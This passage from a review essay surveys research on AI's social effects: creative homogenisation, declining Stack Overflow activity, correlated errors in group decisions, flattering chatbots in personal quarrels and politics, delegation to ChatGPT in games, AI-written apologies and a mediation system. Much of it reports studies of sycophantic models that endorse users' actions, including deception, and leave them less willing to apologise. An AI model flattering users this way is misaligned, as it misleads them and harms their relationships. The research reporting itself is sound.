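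This is the most direct evidence that uniformity can last, but it comes from one short task with about thirty people in each group. Thirty people form 435 pairs, and one person with very ordinary ideas affects 29 of them, so a test that treated every pair as separate evidence would exaggerate how certain the result is.

In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), Kumar, Jordan and colleagues had 460 people practise thinking up uses for everyday objects. Some saw AI-generated lists of uses, some saw AI-generated strategies for thinking up uses, and others worked alone. After a one-minute break, everyone worked without help. Those who had seen strategies produced less original ideas than those who had practised alone, and each person's ideas were more alike. Those who had seen lists of uses showed no significant loss.

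This is the opposite of the pattern in the tutoring trials, where hints did less harm than answers. One possible reason is that people can ignore an idea they don't like, but a strategy such as "combine it with something else" shapes every idea they have next. Kumar and colleagues drew the strategies from one established brainstorming technique, so a human teacher who taught everyone that technique might have had the same effect. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs of persistence in the few studies that tested for it.

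### Restoring variety

Some of the uniformity comes from how people use AI. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment with 300 plots from ten different AI personas, and concluded that the loss of variety may come from giving every writer the same set-up. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made models' answers more varied, but that a method Jiang's team had tried, which alters how a model picks its next word, did not. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that when Wenger and Kenett turned up the randomness, the models started writing nonsense.

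Mixing people and AI can increase variety. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), networks of people, AI systems or both passed stories along over many rounds. The AI-only network's stories were the most varied at first but became less so. The mixed network's stories began about as varied as the human network's and ended as the most varied. People and AI kept responding to each other's work in this experiment, whereas in most others everyone starts from the same AI and nobody sees what anyone else has made.

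Knowledge at Wharton reports similar advice from Meincke and Terwiesch, who suggest that teams vary their prompts, use several models and collect human ideas before turning to AI. Using several models may help less than varying prompts, because the models' default answers are so alike. People working alone also have little reason to follow this advice. In the town example, a chatbot that gave each resident one of the ten ideas at random would bring the chance of a match back to 10%, but most residents would get a worse idea than the repair café. A company could vary its chatbot's suggestions itself, but the average user would then get somewhat worse ones.

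### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Public knowledge can also shrink because people stop adding to it. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs studied Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Questions there had been declining for years before ChatGPT. To separate ChatGPT's effect from this earlier decline, the researchers compared the site with Russian and Chinese programming forums, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where early versions of it were little help. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites.

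The fall was similar for experienced and inexperienced users, and readers' votes gave no sign that the remaining posts had become better or worse. The lost posts were therefore not just repetitive questions from beginners.

This comparison depends on the assumption that the sites would otherwise have followed parallel paths. In 2022, the war in Ukraine disrupted Russian programmers' lives and American technology companies were laying off staff. Stack Overflow also banned AI-generated answers within days of ChatGPT's release. But these events would have had to coincide closely with the launch to explain a drop of this size. Gordon Burtch and colleagues found in 2024 that programming communities on Reddit had not declined in the same way. They suggested that people keep using sites where they have social ties as well as questions to ask, so a site's design may affect how much it declines.

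The evidence on Wikipedia is weaker. Liang Lyu and colleagues compared articles that closely resembled what ChatGPT would write on the same topic with articles that did not. Among popular, newly created articles, those resembling ChatGPT's output lost more views and edits after ChatGPT was released. The comparison accounts for anything that affected all of Wikipedia equally, but not for differences between subjects. A new article about a film, for example, may lose readers sooner than one about a river. Neal Reeves and colleagues compared whole language editions and found no overall fall in reading or editing, although readership grew less in languages where ChatGPT was available.

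Contributions can fall in number without becoming more alike. After accounting for length, Liu and Shu found no sign that 575,000 answers on eight sites in Stack Overflow's network had become more alike after ChatGPT's release. Public knowledge may instead suffer because some answers are never posted, which is the kind of loss that Acemoglu and colleagues model.

### When uniformity helps and when it spreads errors

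Uniformity is often useful. Programmers who name things alike can read each other's code more easily, and hardly anyone needs variety in random seeds. If two siblings get the same correct explanation of what home care costs, they can argue about who should pay rather than about the cost. But if each got the figure from a private conversation with a chatbot, neither knows the other has it until one of them mentions it.

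A shared answer does harm when it is wrong. Suppose five councillors vote on whether an old footbridge is safe. Working alone, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. An AI system is right 90% of the time, its mistakes are unrelated to theirs, and councillors who consult it always follow it.

| Councillors who follow the AI | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
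| One | 96% |
| Two | 94% |
| Three or more | 90% |

In a five-member council, each councillor who switches to the AI becomes more accurate. The first to switch improves the council's results by making one member better informed. But once three have switched, the council does worse than it did without AI, because a majority now makes the same mistakes at the same time.

Real councillors' mistakes are usually related, since they may all have read the same surveyor's report. If they would share errors anyway, following a more accurate AI does them little harm and may well help. The danger is greatest in groups whose members used to find things out separately, such as doctors giving second opinions or employers judging the same applicant. If one employer wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant can try another, but that won't help if all the employers use the same system.

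Agreement also becomes weaker evidence that a decision is right. When five councillors who judged independently all agree, they are wrong only about once in a thousand votes, whereas five who follow the same AI always agree and are wrong one time in ten. A resident who sees only the unanimous vote can't tell whether the councillors judged independently.

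## Experiments on AI advice in conflicts and disagreements

Councillors who all follow one AI system will at least agree with each other, but people in a quarrel usually consult a chatbot separately and give it different accounts. If it sides with whoever is asking, the two sides may end up further apart. This is part of the worry that personalised AI leads people to reason from different premises.

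Experiments on AI advice in conflicts and disagreements seem to contradict one another. In some, a flattering chatbot made people less willing to apologise, or more extreme in their politics. In another, a measurably sycophantic chatbot brought people's decisions closer together. Much of the difference in results arises because researchers variously compared the chatbot with a critical chatbot, a neutral one or no chatbot.

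### How often chatbots take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, on thousands of questions and statements about what users had done or might do. Another AI model judged whether each reply explicitly endorsed the user's action, explicitly declined to, or took no position. The endorsement rate is the share of endorsements among replies that took a position.

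| What the model received | Number | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for general advice | 3,027 | 39% | About 87% |
| Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful acts, such as deception | 6,560 | No figure given | 47% |

The article's headline figure is that AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This appears to be the average of three percentage-point gaps (48, 51 and 47), with the human rate for harmful acts taken as zero. The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers chose posts whose writers had lost the vote. The comparison is fairest for general advice, where models endorsed the user more than twice as often as people did.

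However, a typical model took a position on only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice, so explicit endorsements made up roughly a quarter of its replies. According to an earlier version of the article (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the human answers came from popular Reddit comments and professional advice columnists. Both may be blunter than a friend.

Anthropic's figure for relationship conversations with Claude was much lower, at 25%. But Anthropic did not choose users for being in the wrong, and its classifier used different criteria, including whether Claude pushed back and kept to its position when challenged (Anthropic, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, 2026).

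Some measures of sycophancy also give higher scores to replies that are merely polite. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) reworded people's replies to Reddit posts to sound more receptive without changing their conclusions, and the replies' sycophancy scores rose. Counting explicit endorsements, as Cheng and colleagues did, should be less prone to this error, because a gentle reply can still say that the user was wrong.

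Naveed and Fain (2026) ran a test closer to the siblings' situation in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini 1,591 conflicts, described once from each person's side. Without special instructions, the model cleared both people of blame in 25% of them. Probably nobody was at fault in some of those conflicts, so the figure overstates the problem, but two people who each hear that they did nothing wrong have little reason to apologise.

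### Willingness to make up after a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then tested how such replies affect people. In two experiments, 1,605 Americans imagined themselves as a person in one of four quarrels adapted from Reddit, where other users had blamed that person. They read an AI reply that either endorsed the person's behaviour or agreed with the Reddit users. In a third experiment, 800 people talked to a chatbot for eight turns about a conflict from their own past. The chatbot either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

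The table shows how far people who got the endorsement differed from those who got the criticism, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying how warm the reply sounded | 2.04 points higher (62%) | 1.45 points lower (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, varying whether the reply supposedly came from a person or an AI | 1.53 points higher (43%) | 1.03 points lower (21%) |
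| Live chat about a real conflict | 1.04 points higher (25%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |

Repair meant apologising, taking steps to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. In letters to the other person, half of the participants who had received an endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism. One reason may be that the flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

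The effect was about a third as large in the live chats as in the first experiment with imagined quarrels. People know far more about their own quarrels than about one they have just read, so a chatbot's opinion should influence them less when the quarrel is their own. The researchers had also picked imagined quarrels in which GPT-4o had endorsed the person at fault.

A warm tone did not change the reply's effect on people's judgements. People trusted the advice less if they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Warnings don't seem to reduce this influence either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people discussed a real dispute with a flattering chatbot, and some of them saw a banner warning that it was sycophantic. The banners changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it swayed them.

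All three of Cheng's experiments compared endorsement with disapproval, so they can't show whether the flattering AI made people less willing to apologise than they would have been anyway, or the critical AI made them more willing. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral group because people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, nobody else had judged who was at fault, so the critical chatbot may have persuaded some people to apologise when they had done nothing wrong.

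*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. A second AI step removed any validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies. In a study of 1,099 people, discussing a conflict once with the flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than discussing it with the neutral one.

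This weakens the case that flattery turns people against each other, but it doesn't refute Cheng's result. Someone can see her brother's side and blame him no more than before, yet feel less need to apologise because a chatbot told her she behaved reasonably. But the contrast suggests that the critical chatbot produced a good part of the gap in willingness to repair.

### Flattering advice compared with no advice

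People who don't ask a chatbot about a quarrel may not ask anyone. Suppose a sister and brother disagree about how much she should pay him each month for looking after their father. She thinks £100 is fair and he thinks £300, while an impartial adviser would say £200. Each asks a chatbot, which shifts its answer towards the asker's figure, and each then moves to halfway between their own figure and the chatbot's.

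| Shift towards the person asking | She hears | He hears | Gap if they take the advice at face value | Gap if they correct for the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | – | £200 | £200 |
| £0 | £200 | £200 | £100 | £100 |
| £50 | £150 | £250 | £150 | £100 |
| £100 | £100 | £300 | £200 | £100 |
| £150 | £50 | £350 | £250 | £100 |

If the siblings take a chatbot's advice at face value and it shifts its answer by £50 to flatter them, they end up £50 further apart than with an impartial adviser, but £50 closer than if they had asked nobody. A researcher could truthfully report either result. The advice leaves them further apart than no advice would only when the shift is more than £100. If they know how large the shift is and correct for it, the flattery makes no difference.

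In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had about 1,500 Americans each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of three dollars to give to a stranger, how to invest some money, or whether to support a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, the researchers then randomly assigned them to an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot told to be more flattering, or no chatbot. The conversations lasted up to four minutes.

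The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it brought people who leaned opposite ways closer together. Their average choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart without a chatbot, and the ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The two groups were closer with the chatbot than without it in 25 of the 30 decisions, although many of those individual results could be due to chance.

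Part of this convergence may be an artefact. Three of the decisions were yes-or-no choices, so anyone who changed their answer, even through carelessness, could only move towards the opposing side. When the researchers replaced those choices with measures of how sure people were, the convergence fell to 0.13 standard deviations, a modest effect that carelessness doesn't easily explain. On questions with correct answers, people who had used the ordinary chatbot were also more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations.

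With the more flattering chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the user's leaning, and the convergence almost disappeared, leaving the two camps about as far apart as people without a chatbot. Flattery seems to push people apart, but with the ordinary chatbot the useful information outweighed that effect.

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82% predicted, contrary to the result, that a sycophantic chatbot would push the two camps further apart. The researchers asked about sycophancy just before asking for this prediction, which may have made the experts more pessimistic.

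Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and correct for it, as in the last column of the siblings' table. Their evidence is that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less, though frequent users may differ in other ways. Batista and Griffiths assumed instead that users take a chatbot's examples at face value. Their number puzzle had no group without AI, so it can't show whether people would have done better alone.

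### Political opinions

Political opinions may be harder to bring together. For *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 people discuss gun control, abortion, immigration or healthcare with chatbots that validated or challenged their views. In the first experiment, a control group chatted about owning dogs and cats (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*).

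According to *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025), the validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.7 percentage points more extreme and 4 points more certain. The challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.3 points less extreme than the control group's. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had expected it to.

With the comparison groups side by side, most of the results fit together.

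| Study | Chatbot | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Flattering | Critical chatbot | Less willing to repair a relationship |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Flattering | Neutral chatbot | No more blame, no less perspective-taking |
| Rathje and colleagues | Flattering | Chat about pets | Slightly more extreme, more certain |
| Rathje and colleagues | Ordinary | Chat about pets | No significant rise in extremity |
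| Conlon and Schwardmann | Extra flattering | No chatbot | No clear change |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary | No chatbot | Opposite-leaning people closer together |

Flattering chatbots look most harmful when compared with critical ones, and ordinary chatbots do little harm compared with no relevant advice. But the choice of comparison group doesn't explain all the differences between results. Rathje's flattering chatbot made people more extreme than a chat about pets did, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's extra-flattering one left people about where they would have been without it. The subject may matter, because many Americans identify with a side on gun control but few identify with a way of dividing a budget between two imaginary goods. Conlon and Schwardmann think flattery may do more harm where people's identities are involved, and a family quarrel is probably such a case.

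The two teams agree that flattery influences people less than one-sided information does. Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts made people more extreme, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than the amount of praise did. A chatbot could therefore be kind to the sister with little risk, as long as it also told her what her brother's winter had been like.

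### Three weeks of flattering advice

Repeated conversations with a chatbot may matter more than a single one. In their longest study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, mostly involving questionable choices, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

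People who used the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral one, a small difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. The flattering chatbot's users spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did. They also became almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family.

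Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that being understood effortlessly by a chatbot makes human conversation seem like hard work. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to the flattering chatbot expected that getting a friend, partner or relative to understand them would take slightly more effort. They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough. If the sister feels that way after a chat, she may not ring her brother, even if she blames him no more than before.

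The group without a chatbot did not take the surveys during the three weeks that asked about social contact. The 0.19-point gap could therefore mean that the flattering chatbot lowered satisfaction, that the neutral one raised it, or both. The flattering chatbot had no clear effect on how well people felt others understood them, or on their intellectual humility. Three weeks is too short to show whether the small differences would grow or fade.

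### Why closer choices are not a compromise

Conlon and Schwardmann's result is encouraging about people's judgement, but it is weak evidence on whether they can settle a dispute, because the participants never met. When two people who leaned opposite ways both moved towards the middle, neither was responding to the other or knew that the other had moved. Some of the decisions, such as how much to contribute to a shared pot, affected other participants, but participants could discuss them only with the chatbot.

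If a chatbot persuades the sister that £150 is fair, she gives nothing up by offering it, so she isn't compromising. She and her brother still have to settle any remaining gap. When two strangers move towards the same advice, the result may just be less variety, as it was when a chatbot suggested a repair café to all the residents.

Closer positions can still make a settlement easier. Participants' guesses about what other people would choose also converged, and negotiators with similar ideas of what most people consider reasonable can appeal to that shared standard. But the ordinary chatbot also made people more confident in their final choices, and two confident siblings who are £100 apart may find it harder to settle than if they were £200 apart but unsure.

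Cheng's measure of willingness to repair is closer to what the siblings need, but it also covers only one party and records intentions, not actions. None of these experiments collected reports from the other person in a real quarrel on whether they received an apology or whether it helped. Experiments with AI mediators come closer to this because both sides take part.

### Whether people want flattery

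Several experiments suggest that people prefer flattering chatbots, which gives companies a reason to supply them. Cheng's participants rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality than the critical ones, and were 13% more inclined to return for similar advice. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their chatbots without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Compared with people who chose another chatbot, they were especially likely to say that theirs understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

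Conlon and Schwardmann found the opposite. Their participants rated the extra-flattering chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one on a 5-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, though that difference could be due to chance. The choice of model made a bigger difference, with participants rating GPT-5.2 as 0.18 points more useful than the older GPT-4o.

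These findings are compatible if people like the amount of flattery they already get. Cheng and Ibrahim compared flattery with criticism or neutrality, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann added more flattery to a chatbot that already flattered. Naveed and Fain tested both less and more flattery in one experiment. They had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of the same model. People were clearly less satisfied with a version that put accuracy above agreement (3.76 out of 5) than with the ordinary version (4.41). They were no more satisfied with two versions that added flattery, although with about 50 people per version the experiment could have missed a modest preference.

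The subject probably matters as well. People who have just described a painful quarrel may want much more reassurance than people who want help with a tax estimate. Conlon and Schwardmann's results therefore don't show that demand for flattery is satisfied in personal matters, where flattery is likely to do the most damage.

Companies may have more room to reduce flattery than these preferences suggest. Naveed and Fain's accurate version scored poorly on respect, but they can't tell whether people disliked the chatbot's disagreement or its tone. If it was mostly the tone, a chatbot could disagree more gently and lose few users. People changed their rating of a topic in about 37% of discussions whichever version they used, though the accurate version more often left them less confident.

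### Whether newer models flatter less

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including leading models from the summer of 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. This imbalance had shown no significant trend in either direction since 2024. About three quarters of the models were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, so the experiment's results don't depend on an unusually frank model.

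Sycophancy has both risen and fallen between versions of individual companies' models. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) scored three generations of Google's Gemini and found that average sycophancy rose from 1.43 in Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 in Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in Gemini 3.0. Anthropic reports that sycophancy in relationship guidance halved between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, with improvements in other areas too. A change in relationship guidance could easily not show up in Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison, because their messages were mostly about money, forecasts and games.

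These tests may also miss what users see. Researchers usually reach a model through a programming interface instead of the app, and *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that the same model can be more flattering through one than the other. Conlon and Schwardmann also scored only each model's first reply to a stranger. Many chatbots now store details about their users, and Penn State describes a study in which 38 people used one in their daily lives for two weeks. Over long conversations, the stored details could make the chatbot more likely to agree with them. A woman who has complained about her brother to the same chatbot for months may therefore get a more one-sided answer than these tests would predict.

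## Experiments on AI acting or speaking between people

In the experiments on flattery, a chatbot advised one person, who then decided alone what to do. AI can also act more directly between two people, by deciding for one of them, writing what one says to the other, or drafting an agreement for both. People react badly to AI that decides or writes for someone else, at least when they know about it, but they have reacted much better to AI that mediates.

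### When ChatGPT plays for a partner

In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) report an experiment with 3,552 people. Of these, 2,905 played five two-player games for small sums of money, and the other 647 tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones. In each pairing, an early version of ChatGPT could take over one player's decision, but that player still received the winnings.

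In the trust game, each player starts with five points. The first player can keep all five or send two, which the researchers triple to six. The second player then decides how many of the six to send back. The first player gains by sending points only if more than two come back.

In the stag hunt, both players decide at the same time whether to cooperate. If both do, each gets eight points, and if neither does, each gets four. If only one cooperates, that player gets one point and the other gets five. Cooperating is therefore the better choice for anyone who thinks the other player is more likely than not to cooperate.

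The table also covers three other games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by not cooperating, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split of ten points, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. In the coordination game, both earn more if they pick the same planet from a list of five.

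| Average decision | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides for partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game: sends the two points | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game: points returned, out of six | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Stag hunt: cooperates | 76% | 70% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates | 56% | 49% |
| Ultimatum game: points offered, out of ten | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Coordination game: picks the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |

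The falls are modest, but they appear in every game, and a person lost out each time. Some of the distrust was reasonable, since ChatGPT tended to send little back in the trust game, although participants got no feedback and could not have known this. In the stag hunt, the distrust was a mistake because ChatGPT always cooperated, so anyone who cooperated with it was sure of eight points. The 30% who did not cooperate got five and left the person ChatGPT was playing for with one.

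When participants did not know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved as they did towards a person in all five games, even though they expected many others to delegate to ChatGPT. The study's design may explain part of this contrast. People who knew when ChatGPT was involved made two decisions for each situation, one for a human partner and one for ChatGPT, while people who didn't know made only one. Making both decisions may have encouraged the first group to treat the two differently.

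Participants handed over 38% of their decisions when their partner would know about it and 41% when the partner would not. The small difference suggests that most who delegated were not trying to hide it. Delegating also spared them from writing a short justification, so people might delegate less where it saves no work.

With ChatGPT present, average earnings rose in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma because ChatGPT cooperated more often than people did, although most of the gain went to the other player.

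### Distrust of the machine or of the person

Players may have cooperated less because of how they judged ChatGPT or how they judged the partner who used it. Dvorak and colleagues combined all the decisions into an index of how much they helped the players' earnings. When the partner's decision was randomly assigned to ChatGPT, the index was 0.65, compared with 0.69 for a human decision. When partners could choose whether to delegate, the index was 0.63 for those who did and 0.71 for those who did not.

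About half of the larger gap therefore appears even when the partner had no say, so that half can't be a judgement on the partner. The rest may be a response to the partner's choice, in which case deciding for oneself when one could have delegated works as a small mental proof. This reading is tentative, because Dvorak and colleagues found no significant difference in people's generosity towards partners who had chosen ChatGPT and partners who had been randomly assigned it.

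Some participants first answered seven questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred selfishness or altruism, and ChatGPT then made decisions for them by imitating a person with those preferences. This did not increase their partners' trust in ChatGPT or cooperation with it.

Other experiments suggest that people's reactions depend on how the AI behaves. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe a 2019 study by Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which bots were better than people at getting others to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, until players learned they were playing with bots. But in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, AI agents that mostly acted fairly got as much cooperation as people did, even from players who knew the agents were AI. These agents could also talk to people, which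 ChatGPT could not do in the five games. In both studies, the AI played for itself rather than for an absent person.

Automation can also change how people treat each other. Yasseri and colleagues discuss a 2023 experiment by Hirokazu Shirado and colleagues, in which pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles that got in each other's way. With automatic steering, drivers did not learn to take turns giving way, even after the researchers switched it off. Automatic braking, which left the steering to the drivers, made them more willing to give way. This is some of the clearest evidence that people can fail to form a habit of cooperation when a machine handles the part of a task that requires cooperating.

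A smaller experiment points in the same direction. In *Collaborating with LLM-based Chatbots Can Reduce Prosociality* (Pisch, Undorf and colleagues, 2025), 158 people solved a language task with either a person or a chatbot. Those who had worked with the chatbot were less generous to other people afterwards, but this difference appeared only among women. A difference found in only one part of a small sample may well be due to chance.

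### Apologies written with AI

Glikson and Asscher (2023), in *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context*, asked people to imagine a conflict at work after which a colleague apologised with the help of AI tools. Across three studies, participants found such apologies less authentic and were less willing to forgive. It didn't help if the colleague admitted using the tools. But using only one of the three available tools had neither effect, perhaps because participants thought the apology was still close to what the colleague had meant.

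A general dislike of AI could explain much of this. But if people object because using AI removes evidence about the writer's mind, they should object most when the writing is supposed to show something about the writer. A University of Guelph article describes research by Scott Claessens and colleagues that found this pattern. People tolerated AI help with code or a daily schedule, but judged someone harshly for using it to write a love letter, an apology or a wedding vow.

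This reaction has limits, because readers in Zhu and Molnar's experiments did not suspect AI when they were told nothing. Using AI doesn't seem to make people more suspicious either. Molnar reports in The Conversation that, in two experiments with more than 1,300 people, heavy users of AI were as trusting as people who never used it.

These studies support one part of the mental-proof argument, that readers discount an apology once they know AI wrote it. They do not test whether readers are right to do so. To test that, researchers would have to check whether people who apologise with AI are more likely to repeat the offence than those who write their own apologies. If they are not, readers are penalising people for using AI even though its use indicates little about remorse.

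### Paying to punish AI users

Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, tested whether people would pay to act on their disapproval of those who use AI. First, some people counted emojis in five picture grids for a bonus of 20p per correct answer. Most of them could click a button to see an AI model's answer, which was always right. Then 491 other people in the UK each received 40p, which they could keep or spend on destroying the bonuses of people who had scored full marks. Each penny spent destroyed 5p, and the spender gained nothing.

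On average, participants destroyed 36% of the bonus of people who had used AI on all five grids, and they destroyed more the more someone had used it. Some people in games like this destroy strangers' money for no apparent reason, so the increase with AI use is better evidence of punishment than the 36% figure. Destroying 36p also cost participants only about 7p.

The rules allowed people to use the AI, so those who used it had not cheated. The punishment probably has more to do with fairness than with mental proofs, since people don't count emojis to show their character. People seem to have resented others being rewarded without working for it.

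The results on honesty are more relevant to mental proofs. Some emoji counters had to report how often they had used the AI, while the researchers disclosed the true figure for others. People who reported never using it lost more than people whose records showed no use, apparently because the denial made others suspicious. But heavy users who admitted their use lost less than those whose use the researchers disclosed, so honesty may have earned them some credit.

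### What happened to job applications

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from the Freelancer.com studies, in which employers gave less weight to tailored cover letters after AI made them easy to write. Cui and colleagues also found that the correlation between tailoring and getting the job became negative. Employers may have started treating closely tailored letters as a warning sign, or weaker applicants may have relied on the tool most.

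Most workers sent the AI's draft with little or no change, but a worker was more likely to get an offer when they spent more time than usual editing the draft. An extra standard deviation of editing time was associated with a 0.29 percentage point increase in the chance of an offer, about two thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted applications. Workers may also have spent more time editing applications for jobs that suited them, so the editing may not have caused all of the increase.

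*Labor market signals* (2026) reports that AI improved the letters of weaker applicants most, but did not get applicants more interviews, because it mainly improved standard passages that recruiters gave little weight. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they valued good human-written letters more. In Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that AI can hide differences in skill, or make them clearer if the most skilled people also get the most out of AI.

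The hiring evidence supports the mental-proof argument better than the apology experiments do, because employers changed their behaviour without anyone telling them which letters AI had written. But employers have far more chances to learn than someone who receives an apology.

### The problem with disclosure

Suppose the sister used a chatbot to write her apology. If she says so, her brother will probably think it less sincere, and if she denies it, he may not believe her. If she says nothing, he will probably assume she wrote every word. People who follow a norm of openness are therefore the most disadvantaged by it.

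A legal duty to disclose would have the same weakness unless someone could check compliance. In most of the five games, the 647 judges could not tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones. They did better when they also saw written reasons, because ChatGPT's were more technical. A newer model could probably imitate ordinary reasons more closely.

General warnings that a message might come from AI don't require identifying which messages do, but they hurt people who wrote their own. Zhu and Molnar told some readers that an email could be entirely human or entirely AI-written. The sender scored 0.13 on their scale, compared with 0.39 when readers knew the sender had written the email and −0.94 when they knew the sender had used AI. The warning thus lowered every sender's score by about a fifth as much as known AI use did.

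Dvorak and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act relies on transparency about AI-generated content, yet in their experiment people cooperated least when they knew AI was involved. They suggest combining disclosure with measures that build trust, such as independent testing of AI systems. Testing might have helped in the stag hunt, where players wrongly feared that ChatGPT would not cooperate. It would do little for the apology, because even if the brother knew that a chatbot was safe and accurate, he could not tell from its letter whether his sister was sorry.

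Hiding AI use is not a good way to preserve cooperation either. A player who unknowingly trusted ChatGPT with two points could expect little back, and would have been better off knowing. Hiding it may also stop working once people learn to suspect AI use, as happened in hiring.

A rule might be more useful if people had to say what the AI did, not only whether they used it. Glikson and Asscher's results suggest that readers accept limited help. By saying "I used AI to translate this" instead of "AI wrote this," the sister would tell her brother that the thoughts are still hers. He would still have to take her word for it, but she would have less reason to lie.

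### An AI mediator

When AI works openly for both sides, neither side has to wonder whether the other is using it to gain an advantage. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment in *Science* on such a system, which they called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Several of them later reviewed its prospects in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026).

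Up to five people each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One AI model drafted many statements meant to express what the group had in common. Another used each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system used these predictions to run a simulated election and showed the group the leading drafts. The participants ranked them and criticized the winner. The system used the criticisms to write new versions, which the participants also ranked before choosing between the old winner and the new one. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

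Participants preferred the AI's statements to human ones 56% of the time, and thought them more impartial. That lead is modest, and the human mediators were people given the role for the experiment, so the result doesn't show that AI can outdo a professional. The AI was also much faster, taking seconds where people took several minutes.

Groups were less divided at the end than at the start. Statements revised after criticism also received more approval than the originals, even after the researchers accounted for the extra time participants had spent on them. In a sample chosen to represent the UK population, the views of separate groups moved in the same direction on some questions.

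The system's first statements weighted minority views roughly in proportion to their share of the group, so a lone dissenter among five counted for about a fifth. After the round of criticism, minority views counted for more than their share, perhaps because dissenters had more to criticise. The extra weight could help a group find terms that everyone can accept, but it would make the statements a poor measure of public opinion.

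Participants found common ground but did not strictly compromise, because nobody had to give anything up to honour the statement. The siblings might both approve of a statement that they should share their father's care fairly, and still have to settle who gives up which weekends. The system also relies on people to give their sincere opinions. If the sister had her own chatbot exaggerate her opinion to get a more favourable statement, the mediator would base it on a false account of what she wanted.

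### AI that asks questions before a discussion

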